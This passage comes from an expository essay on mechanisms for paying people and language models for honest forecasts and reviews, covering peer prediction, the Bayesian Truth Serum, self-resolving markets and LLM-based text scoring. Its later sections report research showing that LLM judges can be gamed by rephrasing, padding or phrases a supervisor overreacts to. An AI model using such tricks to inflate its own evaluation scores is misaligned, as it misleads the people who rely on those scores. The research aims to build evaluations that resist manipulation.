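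Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium is strict for beliefs but only weak for reasons. An expert who misstates his probability expects to lose money, because the supervisor will adopt the wrong forecast. But an expert who states it correctly earns the same with any reasons that would justify it.

A false reason does its harm later, when it misleads another expert about which evidence the forecast already includes. Suppose the first mechanic reports the worn belt, which adds 1 to the log odds. The second has also seen the belt, and has found low compression, which adds another 0.5. He correctly enters log odds of 1.5, a probability of 0.82, but writes that the gearbox slips. The friend adopts his forecast, and he collects his full reward. A third mechanic then arrives who has run the same compression test and knows nothing else new. If the second had told the truth, the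 third would have recognised the test and left the forecast alone. Instead, he counts it as new evidence and raises the forecast to 0.88, so he and the friend each lose an expected 0.017 nats.

The scheme also doesn't ensure that experts give all their reasons. If the second mechanic had found one problem worth 1 and one reassuring sign worth −0.5, he could report a single problem worth 0.5 and omit the reassuring sign. The supervisor may ignore reasons that don't fit the stated probability, but this report fits because the total is still 0.5.

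The proof also assumes that false reasons take as much effort to write as true ones. If making up a slipping gearbox is quicker than describing a compression test, the mechanic is no longer indifferent between them, because the made-up reason earns more for the time it takes.

Forecasters take shortcuts when they can. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a US government-sponsored geopolitical forecasting tournament that encouraged written reasons but didn't require them. Of 424,764 entries in the field for reasons, more than 37,000 read "Affirming prior forecast", and the ten most common short phrases made up about 175,000. A supervisor who promises to ignore reports without reasons has to decide whether such phrases count as reasons. Her promise achieves little if she accepts them, but rejecting them requires her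 to judge the quality of explanations, which paying for predictive gain was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A share in later forecasts

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying each expert according to the supervisor's later log scores, so that giving honest reasons is strictly the best strategy. An expert who hides the true basis of his belief makes it harder for later experts to combine their evidence with his, which lowers his own reward. They state this fix in one sentence, without a formula or a proof.

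The idea is sound if everyone who comes later is honest and reads correctly, because no false account can lead to a better expected forecast than the true one, whatever evidence turns up. The expert strictly prefers the truth if a lie would change some later forecast. In the example, the second mechanic would lose his share of the 0.017 nats by lying.

But his share may have to be large. If lying saves him a dollar's worth of effort, he needs about $60 per nat of the later score to be better off telling the truth, even if he is certain that a colleague has run the same test. He needs more if he thinks a colleague probably hasn't. The last expert has no later forecasts to share in, so the repair gives him no reason to be honest unless he thinks others might follow. It also doesn't deter experts from inventing reasons for evidence that no later expert could recognise or build on.

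The form of the expert's share also affects his incentives. Suppose he earned *a* dollars per nat for his immediate improvement to the forecast and *b* dollars per nat for later improvements. The score of the forecast made just after his report would then count towards his pay with weight *a* − *b*. If *b* were larger than *a*, he could profit from giving reasons that left the forecast less accurate at first than it could have been, as long as later experts corrected it. Paying him a share of the later scores themselves, rather than of the improvements, avoids this problem, but the sponsor then pays several people for the same accuracy.

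The repair could partly replace the commitment, because it gives the first expert a motive to write reasons voluntarily, but this would be expensive. His reasons add only 0.02 nats to the second forecast, so if that forecast is the last, he would need a share of about $220 per nat to cover a $5 writing cost.

### What the supervisor has to be like

The supervisor's commitment to ignore numbers sent without reasons goes against her own interest. If the first mechanic sends a believable number without reasons, ignoring it worsens her next forecast by an expected 0.20 nats. The theorem about truthful forecasts implies that she would rather use it. A mechanic who expects her to use his number anyway has no incentive to explain it. If she does ignore it, the next mechanic can read the number, combine it with his own evidence and collect the reward for both.

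She also has to understand the reasons perfectly. In the model, she and the experts share a prior, know how much the experts' evidence overlaps, and can identify every repeated piece. Real experts may describe the same evidence in different words, or give different weights to the same fact. The model also ignores that people often explain themselves because others may not believe a number without reasons. A mechanic whose customer doubts him will give reasons without being paid for them, but he will choose them to convince her.

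Karvetski and colleagues' results suggest that readers are not very good judges of reasons. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated how useful 5,190 written explanations were, without seeing the accompanying probabilities. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the forecasts' accuracy but 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. A composite of reasoning patterns scored by a language model had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. In a second study with different forecasters, human ratings of helpfulness did slightly better than the composite, at 0.19 against 0.16, but the raters again favoured longer explanations.

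These are ratings, and a supervisor who also sees the probability may make better use of the text. Still, if she is more likely to trust longer notes, experts have a reason to pad them. Karvetski and colleagues also warn that forecasters may leave out reasoning that is hard to put into words, or write justifications after the fact. So an expert can give sincere reasons that don't reveal the evidence behind his forecast.

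### Language models as supervisors

Srinivasan and colleagues propose using language models as supervisors. A model can read many explanations and summarise what is already known for the next expert. Its operator can program it to ignore numbers given without explanations, which makes the commitment to ignore them credible, and nobody has to pay it to be truthful. For very large groups of human or AI experts, they suggest a tree of supervisors, in which each local supervisor passes a combined belief and explanation to the one above it.

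*Tell Me Why* contains no experiments and lists experimental validation as a next step. Other studies have tested parts of the idea without the payments. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a language model supervisor combined ten forecasts made by other agents. It scored 0.1168 using only what the agents gave it, and 0.1125 when it could also search the news to settle their disagreements (lower is better). This supports using a language model as the supervisor, but it also suggests that a good supervisor should do some checking independently, whereas the supervisor in the theorems of *Tell Me Why* has no private information.

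In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three language models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When the three models were different and had the same background information, the average log loss of the group's median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Three copies of the same model didn't improve, as the overlap model would predict for copies with identical information, because their ρ is close to 1. But the models exchanged probabilities as well as reasons, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasons. Giving the models extra information also didn't significantly improve their forecasts, which made it hard to test whether they combined their information.

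The result for copies matters for systems such as *Scalable Delphi* (2026). In the Delphi method, experts exchange estimates and reasons over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* uses language models for every role, including experts with different personas and a mediator that passes on their arguments anonymously. If the personas all reason from the same evidence in much the same way, their explanations may add little.

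None of these three systems pays its experts for improving someone else's forecast. A 2022 tournament came closer by giving 169 participants incentives for persuasive argument as well as for accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Rewarding persuasion alone, though, would mean paying experts to change other people's forecasts, whether or not those forecasts became more accurate.

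Payment could also expose weaknesses in the supervisor that unpaid tests miss. If a language model supervisor consistently overreacts to certain phrases, experts who report to it many times can learn which ones. Stating a probability protects the expert from being misunderstood only if the supervisor adopts that probability. If the supervisor moves too little toward it, an expert who wants the supervisor to reach 0.7 may have to claim 0.8.

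### When nobody learns the outcome

Some questions never get an observable answer, such as what would have happened under a different policy. For these, Srinivasan and colleagues adapt an earlier design by three of them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the market's own final forecast. Traders take one turn each, and after every turn the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last forecast is r, a trader who changed the forecast from q₍ₜ₋₁₎ to q₍ₜ₎ receives

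Σ r(y) log [q₍ₜ₎(y)/q₍ₜ₋₁₎(y)].

The last k traders receive a flat fee instead.

The flat fee is there because a trader could easily mislead someone who trades soon after her. Suppose the market stands at 0.5 and a trader's evidence leads her to a forecast of 0.49, though different evidence would have led her to 0.99. The only trader after her knows almost nothing and will trust whatever she enters. If she honestly enters 0.49, the final forecast stays close to that and she earns almost nothing, but if she enters 0.99, the final forecast will be about 0.99 and she earns 0.64 nats.

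A trader's influence shrinks if many traders with their own evidence trade after her and before the market closes. The 2023 paper proves that the largest possible effect of a false report falls geometrically with the number of later signals. If every trader has a separate test that is right 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula six later tests are enough to make honesty strictly best, provided that the others are honest. To have about 20 traders paid by score, the sponsor would then close the market with probability 1/26 after each turn.

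Other equilibria remain. If everyone enters the same forecast regardless of their evidence, nobody can gain by departing from it, although all the scored traders except the first earn zero. A variant that scores each trader against someone a fixed number of turns later is much riskier for the sponsor. If that number is even, traders can alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1, and all earn unlimited rewards. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast limits the sponsor's possible loss.

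*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post by a long-standing critic of markets that settle on their own prices, considers the random ending an improvement. If a tenth of the traders are manipulators pushing in the same direction, they have only about a one in ten chance of setting the final forecast. But the post questions whether traders will be honest when they know the truth will never come out. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that one market settled on its final prices after the scientific replications it was forecasting took too long. But its traders had expected ordinary settlement, so their behaviour is not evidence that the design works.

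In the version with reasons, the supervisor's final belief replaces the outcome. This is a problem because the 2023 proof requires traders' signals to be conditionally independent, while the case for reasons depends on experts' evidence overlapping. Honest reasons help by letting each expert separate out evidence that is independent of what came before, but that evidence may run out. If each expert has half as much new evidence as the one before, all the experts after the first together add at most 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, the same as the first expert alone. Later experts then can't be relied on to outweigh a false first report.

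Srinivasan and colleagues expect misleading reasons to be harder to sustain than misleading numbers, because later experts can correct them. They don't prove this, and it depends on a later expert knowing enough to spot the error and having an incentive to point it out. An expert who thinks the supervisor will go on believing the false account to the end earns more by agreeing with it. If the supervisor is a language model with a lasting bias, experts can earn rewards by moving it towards that bias, even though its forecasts get worse, and there will be no outcome to check them against.

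## Paying for answers that nobody can check

A market that settles on its own last forecast is one way to pay for judgments when the outcome never becomes known. An older way is to pay each person for how well her answer predicts somebody else's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) called this the peer-prediction method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* and designed it mainly for reviews. Some questions about a product have no objective answer, and others have an answer that the payer can't see. For example, only a machine's owners know how often it breaks down, unless they tell others.

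The target is now another person's report. The payer turns each answer into a forecast with a fixed formula, so no human reader can overreact to it, as the car buyer did to the remark about the timing belt. In the original schemes, people choose from a short list of answers, such as "good" and "bad". Researchers have since used language models to extend the idea to free text.

### Predicting the other reviewer

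Suppose Rosa and Tom each try a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. In Miller and colleagues' example, a good product gives a reviewer a good experience 85% of the time, and a bad product does so 45% of the time. Overall, 65% of experiences are good. Rosa has a bad experience. She now thinks the product is probably bad, but Tom still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If Rosa's experience had been good, Tom's chance would have been 71%.

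The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays both reviewers if their answers match. Rosa would then say "good", because that matches an honest Tom 54% of the time and "bad" only 46%. Output agreement therefore suppresses reports of unexpected bad experiences, which buyers most need to hear about.

Under peer prediction, the payer uses Rosa's answer to forecast Tom's, and pays her the log score of that forecast. If she says "bad", the forecast gives "good" a probability of 0.54. If she says "good", it gives 0.71. After a bad experience, and with an honest Tom, her expected scores are

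honest: 0.54 log 0.54 + 0.46 log 0.46 = −0.69
dishonest: 0.54 log 0.71 + 0.46 log 0.29 = −0.75.

Honesty is an equilibrium in general, for the same reason. When Tom is honest, Rosa's choice of answer is a choice of forecast for his experience, and under a strictly proper rule her expected score is highest when she chooses the forecast she believes. The proof requires only that different experiences give Rosa different beliefs about Tom's experience. Miller and colleagues show that this condition can fail only by coincidence.

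The payer can make the payments less negative by subtracting the score that the original 65% forecast would have earned. This leaves her incentives unchanged, and her payment now measures how much her report improves on that forecast. After a bad experience, she expects +0.03 nats for honesty and −0.04 for lying. Averaged over good and bad experiences, honesty earns her 0.015 nats, which is the mutual information between her experience and Tom's. *Water from Two Rocks* (2018) proves the same equality for a related scheme in which people report forecasts.

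These are small rewards for trying a product. If Rosa said "good" without trying it, she would lose 0.009 nats on average, so the trial is worth 0.024 nats to her. If the trial takes a dollar's worth of her time, the payer has to set the rate above about $41 per nat. Miller and colleagues prove that a high enough rate always exists to cover the cost when the other reviewers do their work.

When reviewers report in sequence and the payer scores each report by how well it predicts the next, the last reviewer has nobody to predict and so no reason to be honest. If she isn't honest, the reviewer before her has no reason to be either, and the problem can spread back to the first reviewer. Miller and colleagues propose keeping the last three answers secret until all three are in, and scoring those reviewers against each other in a ring.

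### Everyone says "good"

Rosa earns more by being honest because Tom is honest. If he always says "good", her best answer is also "good", because it leads to the forecast with the highest probability of "good". The same holds for "bad". Both are uninformative equilibria, in which the answers don't depend on the product. The table compares each reviewer's average earnings in these equilibria with those from honesty.

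| What both reviewers do | Output agreement (1 for a match) | Log score (nats) | Log score minus that of the 65% forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.63 | −0.63 | 0.015 |
| Always say "good" | 1 | −0.34 | 0.09 |
| Always say "bad" | 1 | −0.77 | 0.28 |

Honesty is an equilibrium here under peer prediction but not under output agreement. Even under peer prediction, reviewers earn more if they all always answer "good", and they don't have to try anything. Subtracting the baseline makes always answering "bad" the most profitable strategy. The payer expects only 35% of answers to be "bad", so when they all are, the reviewers profit from the payer's error, just as the mechanic profited from buyers who started with a bad forecast.

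Reviewers could also swap the labels, saying "bad" for good experiences and "good" for bad ones. This isn't an equilibrium with the numbers above, because the payer's formula is based on good experiences being more common. But if a reviewer's experience matches the product's quality 80% of the time, whether the product is good or bad, swapping is an equilibrium and pays exactly as much as honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that for a large class of payment rules, honesty can never pay strictly more than every form of relabelling if the payer doesn't know how experiences are distributed. Relabelling requires people to try the product and agree on a code, though, so "always good" is the more practical worry.

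### Answers that are surprisingly common

Miller and colleagues' payer has to know how often good and bad products lead to good experiences. In 2004 the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed a scheme, the Bayesian Truth Serum, that doesn't need this knowledge. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her answer k earns

log [x(k)/y(k)],

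where x(k) is the share of respondents who actually gave answer k, and y(k) is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. The payer also scores her predictions, with an ordinary log score. An answer earns money if it is more common than people collectively predicted, or "surprisingly common".

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why an honest answer should be surprisingly common. People who exaggerate think exaggeration is more common than other people think it is. They therefore expect the average prediction to be too low, because it includes predictions from people who never exaggerate. By the same reasoning, people who never exaggerate expect the average prediction to underestimate how many others never do.

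Suppose a large crowd now reviews Rosa's product. Honest reviewers with bad experiences predict that 46% will say "bad", and those with good experiences predict 29%. Rosa also expects 46% to say "bad", but she expects the average prediction to be only about 37%. So she expects "bad" to score higher, even though she thinks only a minority will choose it. The table gives the scores when everyone is honest.

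| Answer | Score if the product is good | Score if it is bad | Expected after a bad experience | Expected after a good experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | +0.22 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| "Bad" | −0.73 | +0.38 | +0.15 | −0.34 |

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that respondents share prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule, so that everyone with the same answer makes the same predictions. It also assumes a crowd so large that no single answer moves the averages. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys satisfy these assumptions, since like-minded people make quite different predictions. Later designs don't need a very large crowd.

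Uninformative answers are less attractive under Prelec's rule than under Miller and colleagues' rule. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, the answer earns log(1/1), or zero. Prelec showed that in a very large crowd, no equilibrium pays respondents more in total than the honest one.

### Paying for mutual information

In peer prediction, the expected reward for honest answers is the mutual information between two people's experiences. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information as the payment rule. Rosa earns the mutual information between her answers and Tom's, measured over many similar products.

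The data processing inequality, which showed that a blurred note can't earn the mechanic more than a full one, also means that Rosa can't earn more by distorting her answers. Whatever rule she uses to choose them, even a random one, they can't carry more information about Tom's answers than her experiences do. With Miller and colleagues' numbers and an honest Tom, Rosa earns 0.015 nats per product for honest answers, 0.006 if she says "good" after half of her bad experiences, and zero if she always says "good". If she swaps the labels, she still earns 0.015.

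Honesty is a dominant strategy here because this argument doesn't require Tom to be honest. If he answers at random, Rosa earns zero whatever she does. Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that when one honest person starts to distort her answers, nobody's expected payment rises, so a group gains nothing by agreeing to lie. However, Rosa has no reason to make the effort of trying the products if she thinks that nobody else is trying them.

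Mutual information depends on how often each pair of answers occurs, which is hard to estimate from the limited number of answers the payer sees. A 2013 rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh needs very few. The payer pays 1 if Rosa and Tom give the same answer about the same product, and deducts 1 if her answer about one product matches his answer about a different one. If both always say "good", the two amounts cancel. Honest reviewers agree 62.5% of the time about the same product and 54.5% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.08 on average. With only two possible answers, this average is proportional to a version of mutual information that uses absolute differences between probabilities instead of logarithms. But the rule assumes that when one reviewer has a good experience with a product, the other is more likely to have had one too, and honesty is an equilibrium under it, not a dominant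 strategy.

### How many answers the payer needs

Aznag and colleagues studied how many shared tasks a payer needs to keep the stronger guarantee. They call a measure a mutual information if neither person can raise it by distorting their answers and if it is zero when the two people's answers are unrelated. They prove that the average amount by which one person's answer improves the best forecast of the other's is a mutual information under every proper scoring rule. Predictive gain is therefore a mutual information whenever the reader forecasts correctly.

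To pay people by such a measure, the payer needs a formula that takes a handful of answers and gives the right amount on average. Aznag and colleagues prove that with three tasks or fewer, the only measure with such a formula is the one that always pays zero. With four or five tasks and two possible answers, there is exactly one, apart from its scale:

16 [P(good, good) P(bad, bad) − P(good, bad) P(bad, good)]²,

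where P(good, bad) is the probability that Rosa says "good" and Tom says "bad", and so on. Kong had proposed this measure earlier, under the name determinant mutual information. The expression in brackets is zero if the answers are unrelated. Swapping one person's labels reverses its sign, which the square removes. The number four comes from algebra. A formula that uses k tasks can match only a polynomial of degree k or less in these probabilities, and any suitable measure has to contain the squared bracket, which has degree four. With six tasks other measures become possible.

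For Rosa and Tom, the bracket is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875², or 0.04. Kong's method estimates the measure by splitting the tasks into two halves, computing the same expression from the counts in each half, and multiplying the results. With four tasks, honest reviewers like these would earn nothing 95% of the time, receive a payment 2.8% of the time, and owe the same amount 2.1% of the time. The incentive is correct on average, but reviewers would need many rounds to notice it. Aznag and colleagues reduce this randomness by averaging over all possible orders of the tasks.

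No measure based on a scoring rule has a correct formula for a fixed number of tasks. But if the payer chooses the number of tasks at random, the measure based on the quadratic rule, a relative of the Brier score, has a correct formula that needs fewer than three tasks on average.

### Agreeing about the length of an essay

These proofs assume that each person has a single piece of information to report or distort. In practice, people notice several things about what they are judging, some much more easily than others. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, or glance at its length and say "good" if it is long. Everyone sees the same length, so students who grade by length will always agree.

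If half the essays are long, grading by length gives the students 0.69 nats of mutual information per essay. If they judged quality about as accurately as Rosa and Tom judge products, honest grading would give them 0.015. So the worthless grades would earn about 45 times as much. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because the students are reporting length rather than a distorted version of their judgments of quality.

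Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can avoid this if it uses only the reports and no information about how the various signals are distributed. Of any two patterns of signals that the rule can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. In a class where length follows the pattern that pays at least as well and quality follows the other, the reports don't show which signal the students used. Grading by length therefore pays at least as well as honest grading and saves the effort of reading, so every student prefers it.

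Their own solution is to check some of the essays at random. A teaching assistant also grades each checked essay, and the student's pay depends on how well the two grades agree. For unchecked essays, the student gets a fixed amount. Suppose the assistant judges as accurately as a student, and the student earns $20 times the Dasgupta–Ghosh score on checked essays. Honest grading then earns $1.60 per checked essay on average, and grading by length earns nothing on average if length is unrelated to quality. If careful reading takes effort that a student values at 40 cents per essay, the teacher needs to check at least one essay in four.

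Gao and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, the teacher needs more checks if the fixed payment on unchecked essays is replaced with any of the existing peer prediction rules they examined. When everyone else grades by length, peer prediction rewards a student for doing the same, so the incentive from the checks has to outweigh both that reward and the effort of reading. With a fixed payment, the checks only have to make up for the effort of reading, and honesty is a dominant strategy. Some of the same researchers had already used such a system in a large class over three years, and reported that it worked well.

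Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, reply that peer prediction can still work if it pays only for information beyond what graders can get from signals that take little effort to observe. In their example, graders can assess an essay's length, writing style and quality. They always judge length correctly, but judge style correctly 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. Good writing goes with good quality in 80% of essays. If a grader reports only length and style, the report has 0.9190 nats of mutual information with that of a colleague who reports all three. Judging quality too raises this only to 0.9305, so few graders would bother if they were paid for all the information their reports share.

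Kong and Schoenebeck therefore pay separately for predicting the colleague's judgment of quality after accounting for the colleague's reports of length and style. This payment rewards a grader for noticing that a well-written essay is bad or that a clumsy one is good. A grader who looks only at length and style earns 0.0041 nats from it, while one who also judges quality earns 0.0115, nearly three times as much.

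The differences are tiny, so the payer has to magnify them. In the example, two of the ten graders can judge quality with 5 units of effort, and the other eight need 10. The cheapest weights that make careful grading worthwhile for the two are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for style and almost zero for length. The other eight do better not to grade at all. At these weights, an error of 0.01 nats in the payer's estimates would change the payment by more than 4 units, nearly the whole reward for careful work.

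The reply also assumes that careful people know what careless people would say, which is often reasonable. An expert asked which US state is closest to Africa knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida. But the payer has to know which signals take little effort to get, or learn this from many tasks, and has to collect reports of each such signal. If students find a shortcut that nobody reports, the payer can't subtract it, and the objection by Gao and colleagues applies again.

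### Experiments with people

Weaver and Prelec tested the Bayesian Truth Serum by asking people which names, brands and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was lying, careless or mistaken. In a laboratory experiment with 133 people, some were told that the third with the highest truth-serum scores would each earn $25. Among the others, the winners of the $25 were chosen at random. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

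The experimenters had told participants that an MIT professor invented the scoring and that it rewards honesty, so this description alone might have made people more careful. In a second experiment, with 117 people online, they raised the bonus to 25 cents and showed participants what each answer had earned as they went along.

| Incentives | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Second experiment |
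|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for each recognised item | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the effect of the bonus, and it hardly reduced recognition of real items. In the second experiment, people with both incentives earned an average of 35 cents per item, compared with the 8 cents they would have earned by claiming to recognise everything. In a third experiment, 27 people received the payments with no explanation. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items overall, but fewer as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments.

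One result from the first experiment supports the theorists' worries. Weaver and Prelec calculated truth-serum scores for the people who had only the bonus, and in that group, claiming to recognise invented items scored better than denying it. The scores reward honesty when enough other people are honest, but they can reward exaggeration in a group of exaggerators. They also don't correct sincere mistakes. Even with the truth serum, 54% of people in the second experiment claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they took it for "interjection".

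Participants in these surveys answered separately and had little chance to coordinate. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) gave people that chance, in what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Participants played a game together in real time over many rounds and learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Graders who work together all term, or copies of one language model, may be more like these players than like strangers filling in a survey.

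### What only one person knows

Even if everyone is honest, peer prediction rewards completeness only as far as it helps predict other people's answers. Suppose Rosa had a laboratory test that settled whether the product was good, and the payer let her report the result. Her report would improve the forecast of Tom's answer by 0.09 nats, six times as much as her own experience does. So peer prediction can reward expertise that Tom doesn't have, if it helps predict his answer.

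Suppose she finds a fault that will stop the product working in its fifth year and has no effect before then. The fault matters a great deal to buyers, but Tom has had his for only a month, so reporting it doesn't help predict his review and earns her nothing. If half the products were red and half were blue, and both reviewers reported the colour, each would earn 0.69 nats for it.

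## Scoring reviews and model answers by what they predict

Rosa and Tom can each answer only "good" or "bad", so a payer can put the probabilities of all four pairs of answers in a small table and use it to forecast Tom's answer from Rosa's. Written reviews vary too much for a table, but a language model can supply the probabilities instead. Given any text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token in a review gives the probability of the whole review.

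Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, used this to design payments for written reviews. They put Rosa's review in a model's prompt, asked for a review by a second person, and computed the probability of the one Tom actually wrote. Rosa's score is

log Pr(Tom's review | Rosa's review).

This is Miller and colleagues' log score, but the probabilities come from the model instead of the table. The model is now the receiver, and Tom's review is the target.

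### Paying nothing for the abstract

Two reviews of the same paper share a lot that takes no judgment to write. Suppose Tom's review names the paper's topic and points out a gap in a proof. Before seeing Rosa's review, the model gives the topic a probability of 0.01 and the gap 0.02. If Rosa only paraphrases the abstract, the topic's probability rises to 0.5 and she gains log(0.5/0.01), or 3.9 nats. If she also reads the proof and mentions the gap, the gap's probability rises to 0.2 and she gains another 2.3 nats. She can therefore earn almost two-thirds of the full reward by reading only the abstract.

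Lu and colleagues' second mechanism adds the abstract to the model's prompt, so Rosa's score becomes

log Pr(Tom's review | Rosa's review, abstract).

The topic now starts at 0.5, and paraphrasing the abstract gains nothing, while mentioning the gap still gains 2.3 nats. Kong and Schoenebeck handled essay length in much the same way, but their graders had to report the length themselves, whereas the payer here already has the abstract. Reviews can also resemble each other in style, so Lu and colleagues first have a language model rewrite every review in a standard format.

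They prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the model's forecast of Tom's review is always within a KL divergence of ε of the correct one, whatever Rosa has noticed, which they call a strong assumption. The error also grows with the payment per nat. If careful reading costs Rosa $20 more in time than skimming and adds 2 nats, the payer must offer at least $10 per nat. With an ε of 0.5 nats, a false review could then earn her up to $5 more than an honest one.

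Lu and colleagues tested the scores on reviews of 1,000 restaurants and of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020, before reviewers commonly used language models. Average scores fell when they replaced a review with one of something else or deleted every other sentence. Replacing the human reviews of the papers with reviews by GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, lowered the average score by 2.9 without the abstract in the prompt and by 5.4 with it.

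Individual scores varied so much that these averages are a poor guide to any one review. The standard deviations of the differences were 20.5 and 14.7. Since the differences were roughly normally distributed, a human review would have outscored GPT-4's about 56% of the time without the abstract and 64% of the time with it. Lu and colleagues didn't test reviewers who were trying to manipulate the score.

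### Judging text without a reference answer

The same calculation can measure quality when nobody has a reference answer to compare with. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called GEM, which is a predictive gain. It measures how much Rosa's review raises the log probability that a language model assigns to Tom's. If GEM used only the final log probability, Rosa's score would also depend on how predictable Tom's review was.

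The researchers compared GEM with asking GPT-4o to grade reviews directly. On students' reviews of each other's projects, GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.54 with the instructor's, compared with 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM with the abstract in the prompt. But GPT-4o's grades were easier to inflate. It gave higher grades to reviews after a language model rephrased them, or after the researchers added the same meaningless sentences to each. It also graded reviews written from the abstract alone higher than real ones. None of these changes significantly raised the GEM scores.

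When Xu and colleagues used GEM to score reviews written by language models, several large models beat the human average. They suspect this happened because the models repeated strengths and weaknesses already stated in the papers, which human reviewers often leave out to save effort. When they added a summary of those stated strengths and weaknesses to the scoring prompt, the human reviewers came first. Whoever sets up the scoring therefore decides what counts as a complete review by choosing what to put in the prompt. Xu and colleagues also warn that if every reviewer submitted a review by GPT-4o, the method might unfairly rank GPT-4o highest.

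Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the probability calculation by asking a language model whether two texts describe the same thing. They ask this about pairs that do and pairs that don't. The score is the rate of "yes" answers for the matching pairs minus the rate for the others. It estimates the version of mutual information behind the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, and it works with models whose token probabilities aren't available. Robertson and Koyejo note that its guarantee covers people who distort what they know, but not people who add "shared but unhelpful overlap".

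In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on seven sets of reviews, summaries and answers. They counted how often a score rose when they manipulated a text without adding information, and how often it failed to fall when they removed or corrupted information. They also tried a version of the same-source question in which they split the second text into separate statements and asked whether the first text supports each one.

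| Scoring method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations it failed to penalise (of 37) | Correlation with human ratings on two sets of peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 7 | 5 | 0.46 and 0.48 |
| Same-source question, whole texts | 0 | 15 | 0.29 and 0.04 |
| Same-source question, statement by statement | 0 | 3 | 0.20 and 0.47 |
| Language models as judges (range of four) | 18–26 | 4–10 | 0.46–0.54 and 0.53–0.63 |

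The judges agreed most closely with people and were the easiest to manipulate. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave higher scores in 20 of the 30 manipulation tests, but none of the manipulations worked when it answered the same-source question instead.

A score can also resist manipulation because it is insensitive to changes in the text. On two sets of peer reviews, scores from the whole-text question did not fall when the researchers reversed the reviews' verdicts, presumably because a review that calls a good paper bad is still about the same paper. The researchers also fixed all the manipulations in advance. Xu and colleagues recommend further tests in which an adversary searches for whatever raises the score, as a model trained on that score might.

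### Sources, targets and experts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the same kind of payment to evaluate and train language models on questions whose answers the payer can't check. Several participant models answer a question. Each takes a turn as the source, whose answer is being scored, with another participant as the target. A further model, the expert, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. If s is the source, t the target and A their answers, the source earns

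log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t),

where the probabilities are the expert's. The algorithm adds this up over all targets and all experts. The source is the explainer here, and the expert is the receiver. Participants earn nothing as targets, but they don't know which role they are in when they answer.

The expert's prompt presents the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob. It shows their answers to three earlier questions, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. The algorithm then computes the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. The expert can learn from the earlier answers how Bob tends to differ from Alice, so an honest answer from Alice can in principle help it predict a mistaken answer from Bob. Answers typically run from 300 to 1,000 words and include the reasoning, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the conclusion does.

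Experts can earn rewards too. An expert's score is log Pr(A_t | A_s) + log Pr(A_t), so the expert does best by stating its true probabilities both times.

### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem treats each participant's answer as a private signal. It assumes that all participants and experts know the joint distribution of these signals, and that the formulas above determine everyone's reward. Answering and forecasting honestly is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward. The proof is similar to those for peer prediction with short answers. As in those results, other equilibria may give the same expected reward, and a sincere mistake counts as honest.

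The second theorem drops the shared beliefs. Participants and experts instead draw their beliefs independently from the same population, and the payer averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. Two constants limit how extreme the beliefs can be. I₀ is the most that one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L₀ is the largest disagreement about the log probability of any answer. If 𝒜 is the set of possible answers, honesty is an equilibrium to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, when the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

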